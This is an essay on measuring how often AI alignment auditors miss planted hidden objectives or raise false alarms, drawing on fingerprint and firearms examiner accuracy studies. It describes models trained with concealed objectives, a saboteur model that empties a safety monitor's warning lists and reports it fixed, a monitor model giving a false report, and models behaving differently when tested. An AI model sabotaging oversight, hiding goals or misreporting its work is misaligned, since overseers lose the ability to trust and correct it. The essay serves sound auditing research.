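# Measuring the error rates of AI alignment auditors with forensic-style proficiency tests

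## What an alignment audit decides and how it can be wrong

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend. Unwanted goals can arise by accident during training, or someone with access to the training data can put them there. The most worrying case is a hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that it does not disclose when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models trained to have concealed habits, which auditors can use for practice. Some of the models push back gently against AI regulation when policy comes up. Others give researchers from the AI company Anthropic nothing but enthusiastic praise and treat everyone else normally, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees an ordinary model.

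An alignment audit consists mostly of provoking a model and reading its responses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic audits its Claude models before release. An automated agent called Petri takes about 700 written instructions, generates some 2,100 transcripts of the model at work, and scores and summarises them. A human researcher then reads the reports, opens the worst-looking transcripts and reaches a conclusion. Other auditors also use tools to examine a model's internal activations.

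The developer then uses the result to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or order more tests. Anthropic has also cited its audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage its work, and that argument depends on the audits being accurate.

### Scoring auditors against a known answer

Real audits give auditors almost no feedback on their accuracy. If they clear a model and nothing bad happens, the model may be sound, or it may have a goal that no situation has yet triggered. If they flag a model, the developer will probably retrain or shelve it, and then nobody learns whether they were right. Later incidents reveal a few misses, but only those that caused visible trouble, so they are not a representative sample.

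The solution is to test auditors on models whose status the tester already knows. A planted model is one that researchers trained to have a known hidden objective or behaviour, and a clean model is one in which they planted nothing. Auditors examine a mixture of both without knowing which is which, and each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Auditors flag the model | Auditors clear the model |
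|---|---|---|
| **Planted model** | Hit | Miss |
| **Clean model** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses), which is 1 minus the hit rate
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct clearances)

The hit rate is how often an auditor flags models that have a planted behaviour, and the false alarm rate is how often the auditor flags clean models. Neither means much alone, since an auditor who flags every model scores 100% on both. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so researchers can use it to measure hit rates but not false alarm rates.

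Sorting verdicts into two columns also requires a cut-off, which the table doesn't show. The auditor in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues gave each model a probability of being a saboteur: above 97% for the three planted models and below 50% for the two clean ones. Any cut-off between those figures yields a perfect score. But the auditor also noted red flags on the clean models that a real audit would have followed up, so a rule of flagging every model that needs a follow-up would have produced false alarms. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a hit rate should be reported with its cut-off. The table also has no cell for cases where the auditor declines to decide.

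A "clean" model is one in which nobody planted anything, but it may still behave badly. One of the two clean models, while acting as a monitor, gave a plainly false and misleading report. Flagging that model would be a false alarm if the auditor's task is to find models with a goal of sabotage, but the auditor could reasonably call it a hit if the task is to find any unintended behaviour. The tester has to decide which task applies before the audit starts, because afterwards everyone will have a preferred answer.

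### Three verdicts that need separate scores

Auditors tend to report that something is wrong with the model, that a particular objective explains it, and that certain transcripts or measurements are the evidence. They can be right about any one of these claims and wrong about the others.

An auditor examining the model that flatters Anthropic researchers might notice some gushing feedback and report that the model is a flatterer, without discovering that the praise depends on who is asking. The auditor would be right that something is wrong with the model but wrong about its objective. A developer who then retrains the model against flattery in general may leave the real trigger in place.

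Auditors can also reach the wrong verdict from good evidence. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, Petri's summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall reports failed to flag two of the three saboteurs because the incriminating cases were lost among thousands of others. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem with their investigator agent, an AI system that uses a set of tools to carry out an audit by itself. The agent sometimes observed the planted behaviour but mistook it for an incidental quirk.

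An audit can also reach the right verdict on thin evidence. In one transcript that Treutlein and colleagues print, a saboteur model has to repair a crashing safety monitor. It replaces the monitor's lists of warning patterns with empty ones and reports the service fixed. A careless programmer under time pressure might do much the same, so a single edit like this does not distinguish sabotage from bad engineering. The standard of proof changes the results considerably. When the researchers had an AI grader look for any flaw that could indicate sabotage, even the clean models scored above zero, but they scored zero when the grader was restricted to open statements of intent or destructive acts that no mistake could explain.

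Each claim therefore needs its own scoring rule. The two-by-two table is enough to score the claim that something is wrong. To score a claim about what the objective is, the tester must specify how closely a description has to match and how many attempts the auditor gets. In AuditBench, the agent submits up to ten candidate behaviours, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted one. This is a reasonable way to compare tools but a generous standard for a working auditor, because a developer who receives one real objective and nine false ones still has to find out which is real. The tester should also record which objectives auditors name in clean models, where every such claim is wrong.

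Scoring "this is the evidence" takes more work because someone who does not know the model's status has to read the cited material, judge whether it supports the claim, and ideally reproduce the behaviour.

### Where the fingerprint comparison fits and where it strains

Forensic scientists have been measuring this sort of expert judgement for longer than anyone in AI. Their main instrument is the black-box study, which scores examiners' answers on items of known truth without looking at how they reached them. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), published by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes the approach as treating education, experience, technology and procedure as a single entity. This suits alignment audits rather well, because two audit teams may use quite different tools, neither may be able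 to explain exactly how it reached its judgement, and the client mainly wants to know how often each is right.

A fingerprint examiner gets a latent print from a crime scene and a controlled print from a known person, and decides whether they have the same source. The examiner can only call the latent print unsuitable for comparison or answer identification, exclusion or inconclusive. An alignment auditor gets a model but no second item to compare it with, and nobody can list in advance all the objectives the model might have.

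Clearing a model is a weaker statement than excluding a fingerprint. An examiner excludes a print after comparing two items and finding that they disagree, whereas an auditor clears a model after searching for a while and finding nothing convincing. A longer search or a better tool might have changed the auditor's answer. An auditor's hit rate therefore applies only to a given amount of time, access and equipment, and it also depends heavily on what the testers chose to plant.

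Open search can also make false alarms more likely. Suppose an auditor follows 50 lines of inquiry on a clean model, and each has a 1% chance of turning up something that looks like a hidden objective. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one spurious finding is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Real lines of inquiry overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a wider search still produces more spurious findings unless the auditor checks each one before believing it. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their tools, particularly one that steers a model towards honesty, sometimes produced output suggesting misalignment where there was none.

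Unlike a fingerprint, which stays the same whoever examines it, a model's behaviour can also depend on whether the situation resembles a test. The forensic studies have no equivalent of this problem, and Treutlein and colleagues list it among the things their experiment did not cover.

Alignment audits can still borrow the forensic method. Forensic scoring applies almost unchanged when the auditor gives a yes-or-no answer about whether something is wrong with a model whose status the testers already know. The analogy helps least when the auditor has to name the model's objective.

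### What a flag is worth

Suppose a team whose rates are known from such a test flags a real model. The developer needs to know how likely the model is to have a hidden objective, given that flag. The hit rate is a different probability, the chance of a flag when a hidden objective is present. Calculating the probability the developer needs also requires the base rate, which is the share of models that have a hidden objective.

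Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the share of models with a hidden objective. Bayes' rule gives:

P(hidden objective, given a flag) = *hp* ÷ [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose an auditor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 5% of models are affected. The auditor correctly flags 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all models and wrongly flags 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, for a total of 0.14. The share of flagged models that are affected is therefore 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32%.

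For example, if 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, the auditors might flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound models. Only 45 of the 140 flags would then be correct. Sound models are so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common hidden objectives are in real models. The answer depends heavily on this figure, as the next table shows for a hit rate of 90%.

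| Share of models affected | Chance a flag is right, false alarm rate 10% | Chance a flag is right, false alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

When hidden objectives are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag far more than catching the last few planted models does. With 5% of models affected and a false alarm rate of 10%, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of flags that are correct from 32% to only 34%. The bottom row is relevant to test results because testers often plant something in half or more of their models, which is an efficient way to estimate a hit rate. In such a set, a flag is nearly always right, but the same auditors' flags would be wrong much more often in a population where almost every model is sound.

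The National Institute of Justice reports a false positive rate of 0.1% for the best-known fingerprint study but wrongly explains it as one error in every 1,000 declared matches. The figure comes from six errors in 4,083 comparisons of prints that did not match. The share of declared matches that were wrong is a different quantity because it also depends on how many matching pairs the study included.

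A 32% chance is high enough to justify following up on a flag. It is more than six times the chance before the audit, and a few days of follow-up work are a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a model that sabotages its users. But 32% is too low to justify announcing that a competitor's model is treacherous. If a second audit with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to 81%, provided the two teams' errors were independent. Teams that share tools will tend to make errors on the same models, which makes the increase smaller.

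The same arithmetic applies to clearances. In the example, the auditors clear 860 models, five of which have a hidden objective, so the chance that a cleared model has one is about 0.6%, down from 5% before the audit. If the hit rate were 40% and everything else stayed the same, that chance would be 3.4%. A developer who cites a passed audit as reassurance is relying on the hit rate, even if no one has measured it.

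### One team or a whole profession

An error rate can describe a whole profession or a particular team. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), an appeals court recommended that prosecutors seek to show the error rates of individual expert witnesses instead of a rate for the whole forensic discipline. A black-box study with many examiners estimates the rate for the discipline. A proficiency test estimates the rate for one working examiner, team or laboratory, using items whose true answers the tester knows.

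An individual audit team's error rate can be far from the average for all teams. If ten teams have a mean false alarm rate of 10%, all ten may have a rate of 10%, or nine may have a rate of 5% and one a rate of 55%. A legislator deciding whether to require audits at all can use the mean, but a developer about to hire a particular team needs that team's own rate.

Estimating a profession's error rate and testing a single team also require different designs. To estimate the profession's rate, a researcher needs many auditors who are as representative as possible of those who do the work, but each auditor needs to judge only a few models. To test one team, the tester needs enough models to measure that team's error rate from its results alone, which takes a long time when a single audit can take days.

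By this division, the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is closer to a proficiency test. Its one human auditor, Samuel Bowman, used Anthropic's own tools to audit five models, and he has much the same role in Anthropic's real audits. The result is informative about that team, but not about an outside firm with different people and tools.

### The audits promised for 2026 and 2028

Outside firms will soon do this kind of work under public commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether those controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House added dates, and the companies agreed to hire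 the auditor by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028.

Neither commitment appears to set a standard for how accurate the auditors must be. The White House timetable includes minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, but these apply to the companies' internal controls. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and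 would gain from stricter entry rules, but Mascellino's account of the two-page text contains no such definition either.

The Illinois Act is more specific about auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The audit clause doesn't mention hit rates, false alarm rates or proficiency tests, though a proficiency test would be an obvious way to demonstrate competence.

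The Illinois audit also examines something different, a developer's compliance with the Act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that this means checking the developer against its own published safety framework, without evaluating the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. An auditor could therefore meet the requirement in full without testing a model for a hidden objective. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which can include failing to have the audit done, but lists no fine for an audit that reaches the wrong answer.

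## Accuracy studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners

Police had used fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran a large study of how often examiners make mistakes. According to the essay *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, a 1985 FBI manual called the method infallible, and in 2003 the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit said on *60 Minutes* that the probability of error was 0%. A few months later, the FBI admitted that its top examiners had made a mistake.

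### The Mayfield case and the demand for error rates

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after its examiners wrongly matched him to a fingerprint connected with the 11 March bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, which killed more than 190 people. The FBI held him for two weeks as a material witness and later apologised. *More than Zero* (Cole, 2005) points out that almost nothing besides the fingerprint implicated him. Mayfield had no passport and said he had not left the United States in ten years.

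According to the National Institute of Justice, the FBI then suspended some of its work, began a two-year review of casework and asked an international committee to examine the error. It also set up an internal committee to look at the science. In 2006 that committee concluded that fingerprint comparison involves more subjective judgement than methods such as the chemical analysis of seized drugs, and it recommended black-box testing.

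Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, a judge deciding whether to admit scientific testimony may consider the method's known or potential error rate. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had done a systematic, controlled study of the accuracy of fingerprint identification. It was just as critical of the research on firearms examiners, who judge whether a bullet or cartridge case was fired from a particular gun. The Academy suggested that forensic scientists learn from medicine, where researchers had long measured how accurately doctors read diagnostic images.

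The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised the US president, turned these complaints into criteria in 2016. The criteria address when a court should admit expert testimony that relies on comparing features, a question PCAST (2017) restated in an addendum. PCAST first required "foundational validity", which means that studies have shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It separately required "validity as applied", which means that the examiner in the case at hand used the method reliably. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST wanted more than one black-box study, and it did not accept training or years of experience as a substitute.

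Of the seven methods PCAST assessed, only fingerprint comparison and the simpler kinds of DNA analysis met the standard for foundational validity, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. Firearms examination fell short because PCAST found only one appropriately designed study. PCAST still left it to the courts whether to admit firearms evidence. *PCAST on "Foundational Validity," Evidentiary Reliability, and the Admissibility of "Firearms Analysis"* (2016) describes this combination as puzzling. Alignment auditing would not meet this standard for foundational validity today, because nobody has run a study of this kind with a large number of auditors.

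### How the 2011 fingerprint study worked

The FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, conducted the study that persuaded PCAST about fingerprints. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers. They had a median of ten years' experience, and 83% held a professional certificate.

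The researchers first built a bank of test items from 356 latent prints. They took these from 165 fingers of 21 people, so they knew who had left each one. They then paired the latent prints with 484 controlled prints to make 744 pairs, of which 520 matched and 224 did not.

Two fingerprints picked at random usually look quite different, so an examiner who saw only non-matching pairs of that kind would hardly ever make a false identification. Ulery and colleagues therefore searched an FBI database of prints from more than 58 million people and took their non-matching pairs from the difficult comparisons the search produced. Examiners face such comparisons in casework too, because a database search is designed to return the most similar prints it can find, whether or not any of them comes from the right person.

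A test of alignment auditors needs the same care with its clean models. If every clean model is bland and well behaved, a low false alarm rate is weak evidence of how the auditors would handle a sound model with odd habits.

Each examiner received a random selection of about 100 pairs, on average 69 that matched and 33 that did not. Examiners first saw the latent print alone and judged whether it was good enough to use. If they judged it usable, the software showed the controlled print, and they chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. They could not return to an earlier pair. They had several weeks to finish. The researchers asked them to take the same care as in casework and promised them anonymity.

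This produced 17,121 decisions. In 23% of them, the examiner rejected the latent print as unusable and made no comparison.

### What the examiners got wrong

In these studies, a false positive means that an examiner matched two prints from different people, which corresponds to a false alarm in an alignment audit. A false negative means that an examiner ruled out a match between two prints from the same finger, which corresponds roughly to a miss.

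Ulery and colleagues counted six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, or 0.1%. Those comparisons include only latent prints that the examiner had judged good enough for an identification. Five examiners made the six errors, and at least three of the five were certified. Most of the errors involved prints left on galvanised metal and developed with glue fumes and pale grey powder, which can make ridges appear light instead of dark. The examiners rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult.

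False negatives were far more common. Examiners made 450 of them in roughly 6,000 comparisons of matching pairs, a rate of 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of the participants had said they were unaware of wrongly excluding a print since their training. They were probably being honest, since an examiner who wrongly excludes a suspect rarely hears about it.

Examiners also reached the correct conclusion less often on matching pairs than on non-matching ones. Ulery and colleagues suggest that much of this difference arose because examiners typically need less information to exclude a print than to identify one, and because the matching pairs in this test included more poor-quality prints. They add that the profession regards a false identification as worse than a false exclusion.

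Error rates also varied widely between items. Examiners made no false negatives on half of the matching pairs they compared, but on one pair with a badly distorted controlled print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the match. An examiner in court is usually testifying about one particular print, and the overall false negative rate of 7.5% can be a poor estimate of the chance of missing a match on that print.

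Ulery and colleagues also calculated how often each kind of verdict was right, a quantity that the National Institute of Justice confused with the false positive rate. Identifications were correct 99.8% of the time, and exclusions were correct 88.9% of the time. Both figures apply to a test in which 59% of the comparisons were matching pairs.

### What a second examiner would have caught

In ordinary casework, a second examiner checks every identification. The 2011 test omitted this step, but an average of 23 examiners judged each pair, so the researchers could work out how often a second examiner would have repeated an error.

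No two examiners made the same false identification. On one of the pairs that produced a false identification, 29 other examiners compared the same prints and none declared a match. Ulery and colleagues concluded that an independent second examination would have caught all six false identifications. They inferred this from examiners' separate answers, as nobody in the experiment checked anyone else's work, and six errors are a small number to generalise from.

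Ulery and colleagues also require that the second examiner not know, or be able to guess, what the first one decided. If a laboratory sends only its identifications for checking, the checkers know the earlier answer before they open the file. The researchers therefore propose sending checkers a mixture of identifications, exclusions and inconclusive results. A second opinion is not much protection in itself, since more than one FBI examiner had endorsed the match in the Mayfield case.

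Second examiners would also have caught most of the false negatives. Of all the matching pairs presented to examiners, including those whose latent print they rejected as unusable, they wrongly excluded 5.3%. If examiners' errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair about 0.3% of the time (0.053 × 0.053). The researchers estimated the true figure at 0.85%, roughly three times as high, because some pairs misled many examiners. A second examiner would therefore repeat a wrong exclusion about 16% of the time (0.85 / 5.3).

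If the same pattern holds for alignment audits, a second team will be better at removing the first team's false alarms than at finding what it missed. A hidden objective that is hard for one team to trigger is probably hard for the next team too. A developer who wants an independent check should not tell the second team what the first one concluded.

### From a computer test to a courtroom

Ulery and colleagues were careful not to overgeneralize from their results. They had no list of all US examiners to sample from, and they said average performance across such a varied profession was of limited value. They tested one stage of the process, on a screen, with examiners who knew they were being tested.

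Lawyers used the study's results almost immediately. The National Institute of Justice describes the case of Donny Love, who had organised the bombing of a federal courthouse in San Diego and asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence against him. The judge refused, citing the study's six errors in 4,083 comparisons. Judges in two later cases, in 2013 and 2016, also relied on the study.

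The Institute regards the measured rates as an upper limit for casework because the researchers chose hard comparisons and left out the second examiner, both of which would raise the error rate. But people who know they are being tested may work more carefully or avoid risky identifications, which would lower it. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the claim of an upper limit remains a guess.

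### The fingerprint study published in 2025

Before the FBI studied the accuracy of fingerprint examiners again, it had replaced its fingerprint database with a larger system, Next Generation Identification, which is better at finding similar prints. That helps investigators, but the wrong candidates it returns also look more like the right one. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether examiners were now making more false identifications.

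Hicklin et al. (2025) recruited 156 fingerprint examiners. The registration form, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 (LatentBB22)*, limited participation to people who had done independent casework in the previous two years. The researchers built a bank of 300 print pairs, using latent prints from 23 people, and assigned each participant 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that participants did not know these proportions and could not skip pairs or change their order.

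The researchers received 14,224 responses, somewhat fewer than the number of comparisons they had assigned, because some examiners did not finish. They report each rate as a share of all responses to the relevant type of pair, including those where the examiner found the latent print unusable.

| Examiner's answer | Matching pairs (2,830 responses) | Non-matching pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
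| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false positives) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false negatives) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Comparing the 4.2% false negative rate directly with the 7.5% from 2011 overstates the drop, because the 4.2% includes unusable prints in its denominator and the 7.5% does not. The rate fell from 7.5% to 5.0% if unusable prints are excluded from both figures, and from 5.3% to 4.2% if they are included. Examiners may have improved a little, or the prints may have been easier.

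With the same adjustment, false positives are about 0.24% of comparisons, compared with 0.15% (before rounding) in 2011. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence of a real increase, and they suggest that laboratories' precautions for database searches may be working. The next finding makes any comparison of the two rates somewhat unreliable.

One participant made most of the false identifications. The published percentage implies a total of between 18 and 28, so this person must have made at least ten on about 80 non-matching pairs, a false positive rate above 10%. The other 155 examiners had a combined rate of at most about 0.1%. Without this participant, the published rate would have been less than half as high. In the 2011 study, by contrast, five people made six errors, which is about the spread that chance alone would produce.

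The 0.2% average therefore overstates the error rate of nearly every examiner in the study and greatly understates that of one. A study of only five or six teams of alignment auditors might include no team as error-prone as that examiner, or it might include one that largely determines the average.

Again, no second examiner repeated any of the false identifications, but one person made most of them, which weakens the evidence that examiners' errors are independent. Other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions, close to the 16% implied by the 2011 figures.

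The change in the mixture of pairs also made identifications less reliable. Examiners in the 2025 study made about 1,770 correct identifications, and between 1.0% and 1.6% of all their identifications were wrong, compared with 0.2% in 2011. Most of the difference arose because the later examiners saw four non-matching pairs for every matching one. For the same reason, an auditor's flag is less reliable when hidden objectives are rare.

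### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners use a comparison microscope to examine the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. The one firearms study that PCAST accepted came from the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa. In that 2014 study, Baldwin and colleagues gave 218 examiners 15 cartridge case comparisons each and estimated a false positive rate of 0.939% and a false negative rate of 0.367%.

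The Ames Laboratory and the FBI then ran a larger and harder study. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues first described it in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), and Monson, Smith and Peters published the journal version, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022). The participants were 173 volunteers working in 41 states. The researchers excluded FBI examiners to avoid a conflict of interest.

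FBI staff fired more than 28,000 rounds to produce the test items. To make the task difficult, they mostly used guns with new barrels and slides that the factory had made one after another with the same tools, so different guns could leave very similar marks. They also used ammunition with steel cases, which take marks less clearly than brass.

Each packet contained 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set had one item of unknown origin and two from a single known gun, and the examiner had to decide whether that gun had also fired the unknown item. The sets were independent of one another. On average, about a third of the sets in a packet were true matches, but the share varied between packets, and no item was guaranteed to have a match.

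In an open-set design, some samples have no match in the set the examiner is given. Suppose a tester instead gave an examiner ten bullets and ten guns and said that each gun had fired one bullet. After confidently matching nine, the examiner could get the tenth right without looking at it, so the test would underestimate false positives. A similar problem arises if an alignment tester tells auditors that exactly three of five models have planted flaws, because an auditor who has found three can clear the other two without examining them further.

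The organisers also kept two groups of staff apart. The group that dealt with the examiners knew their names but not which sets matched. The group that prepared and scored the packets knew the answers but knew the examiners only by code. The groups exchanged packets in sealed envelopes, and the first group checked returned packets for anything that might identify the examiner before handing over the results.

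This arrangement is worth copying in tests of alignment auditors. Auditors who spend days on a model will have questions about access, tools and odd outputs. If the person who answers them also trained the model, their replies could unintentionally reveal whether there is something to find.

The study had three rounds. The researchers measured accuracy using only the first, in which examiners judged 8,640 sets. To measure how consistent the answers were, they sent some packets back to the same examiners under new labels in the second round and sent packets to different examiners in the third. They collected 20,130 comparisons across the three rounds.

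The first round produced these errors:

| | Non-matching sets wrongly called a match | Matching sets wrongly eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| **Bullets** | 20 of 2,842 (0.70%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.92%) |
| **Cartridge cases** | 26 of 2,835 (0.92%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.76%) |

Monson and colleagues prefer slightly different headline figures, such as 0.656% for false positives on bullets, which come from a statistical model that lets error rates vary by examiner. In all these percentages, inconclusive answers are included in the total number of comparisons but never counted as errors, and examiners gave an inconclusive answer for about two-thirds of the non-matching bullet sets.

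Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets. Five of them made one error each, two made two, one made three, and two made four. If the errors had fallen at random on examiners with equal workloads, about 19 would have made at least one. The worst performer wrongly identified 4 of 18 non-matching sets and the next worst 4 of 22. Without those two, the false identification rate for bullets would fall from 0.70% to 0.43%.

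Errors were similarly concentrated across the whole first round, where Chumbley and colleagues attribute 54 of the 112 errors of all kinds to 13 examiners. About 80% of the participants made no error on bullets, and nearly the same share made none on cartridge cases. Monson and colleagues found no link between errors and years of experience or type of training, so a client could not have avoided the weak examiners by reading their CVs. Identifying them would have required a test, and one with about 16 non-matching bullet sets per person would identify only the worst.

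Several participants objected that the test didn't let them use their normal tools. One pointed out that in a real laboratory, an examiner who suspected misleading marks from the factory could quickly settle the matter by taking a cast of the barrel. Others were reluctant to eliminate a gun without knowing how many shots it had fired between the two samples. Monson and colleagues suggest that the difficult material makes their error rates an upper limit for casework. But as with the fingerprint study, the participants knew they were being tested, and they could answer inconclusive when a set looked risky.

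### Whether 28 studies add up to evidence

PCAST had faulted firearms examination for having only one good study. By 2022 the field had a second, larger one from the same laboratory, with similar false positive rates, and several smaller ones from other researchers. It would have had a strong case for meeting PCAST's standard if the number of studies had been the only obstacle.

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 such studies. They concluded that none can establish the validity of firearms examination, and that examiners' error rates remain unknown, both for individuals and for the profession. The statisticians drew the studies from the journal of the firearms examiners' association, reviews published by Interpol, the studies that PCAST had considered and those that examiners had put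 forward in reply to PCAST. They excluded pilot studies.

Their objections concern both the design and the analysis of the studies. No research team had calculated beforehand how many examiners, guns and bullets it would need, or shown that its participants, weapons and working conditions resembled those in real casework. Most teams in effect treated inconclusive answers as correct or ignored them. When teams published confidence intervals, they did not allow for some guns being harder to judge than others. Apart from a few small studies with complete data, no study had dealt properly with missing answers.

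Cuellar and colleagues think that the missing sample-size calculation makes the other faults worse, and that any one of those other faults is enough to make a study unsound. They also reject combining the studies, because a fault shared by all of them would remain in the combined results.

Cuellar and colleagues take their standards from medicine, particularly the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests. The comparison is a good one, because a radiologist looking for cancer in a mammogram and a firearms examiner looking at a bullet both make a trained but subjective judgement about an image. Medical researchers have run studies that meet these requirements. Cuellar and colleagues accept that it would be harder for firearms, where somebody would first have to work out which guns and ammunition criminals use, but they do not think the difficulty excuses skipping that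 step.

Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) reply in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that one of these flaws does not necessarily prevent a study from adding to a strong body of research. They worry that readers will take the critique to mean that a study with a single flaw is useful only for planning a better one. But they agree that the research as a whole must avoid these flaws, and that it apparently has not, based on the evidence Cuellar and colleagues present.

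The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thinks existing studies have established how often firearms examiners make mistakes in casework. They differ over how much evidence a flawed study provides, which depends a good deal on whether other studies share its flaw.

Suppose one team tests examiners only on Berettas and another only on Glocks. Neither result applies to handguns in general, but together they cover more makes than either does alone. Chin and colleagues are right about cases like this. But if every team recruits volunteers who know they are being tested, adding more teams doesn't remove any bias this causes. The pooled estimate will look more precise and may be just as wrong, which supports Cuellar and colleagues' objection to pooling.

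A study can support some conclusions even when it is too flawed to estimate an error rate reliably. A single false identification refutes the claim that the probability of error is zero. In the larger Ames study, examiners declared a match for 77% of the matching bullet sets and 0.7% of the non-matching ones. Volunteers, missing answers or an unusual choice of guns probably could not produce a gap that wide if examiners had no skill. But those faults could easily have changed the 0.7% severalfold, and a court that hears "less than 1%" is relying on that number.

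The finding that errors cluster in a few examiners is also fairly reliable, because it requires only that examiners differ in accuracy. A sample of volunteers can show that they do, though it cannot show how many weak examiners work in the country's laboratories.

Cuellar and colleagues make the stronger case on the main question. The existing firearms studies show that examiners have real skill and that some are much worse than others, but they do not provide an error rate that anyone should apply to casework. The objection about volunteers also applies to the fingerprint studies, which Cuellar and colleagues did not review, and it makes the 0.1% and 0.2% figures less reliable as descriptions of everyday work.

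Researchers who test alignment auditors can still choose which flaws their studies will share. An experiment with five models and one auditor, like the one by Treutlein and colleagues, can contribute to a body of evidence if the next team uses different auditors and trains its planted models differently. If ten teams all test their auditors on the 56 models in AuditBench, they will measure the hit rate on those models more precisely, but all their results will be affected by whatever is unrealistic about the models.

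## How inconclusive answers change an error rate

Examiners in the larger Ames study judged 2,835 non-matching sets of cartridge cases. Their false positive rate was 0.92% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 51.5% if they count as wrong. Cuellar and colleagues listed the handling of inconclusive answers among the faults of firearms research. Studies of alignment auditors could easily repeat this fault, because auditors' reports often give no verdict.

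### Four rules for the same answers

The two-by-two table of hits and false alarms needs a third column when examiners can answer "inconclusive". Each letter below is a count of answers.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pairs** | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| **Non-matching pairs** | *d* | *e* | *f* |

There are *d* false positives and *c* false negatives. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) sets out four ways of turning these counts into error rates.

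| Inconclusives are | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | *d* ÷ (*d* + *f*) | *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*) |
| Correct | *d* ÷ (*d* + *e* + *f*) | *c* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*) |
| Given half credit | (*d* + 0.5*e*) ÷ (*d* + *e* + *f*) | (*c* + 0.5*b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*) |
| Wrong | (*d* + *e*) ÷ (*d* + *e* + *f*) | (*c* + *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*) |

For the non-matching cartridge cases, Monson and colleagues report 26 identifications, 1,434 inconclusives and 1,375 eliminations, which gives these false positive rates:

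- ignored: 26 ÷ 1,401 = 1.86%
- correct: 26 ÷ 2,835 = 0.92%
- half credit: (26 + 717) ÷ 2,835 = 26.2%
- wrong: (26 + 1,434) ÷ 2,835 = 51.5%

Cuellar and colleagues give the last figure as 51.4%, apparently because they cut off the final digits instead of rounding.

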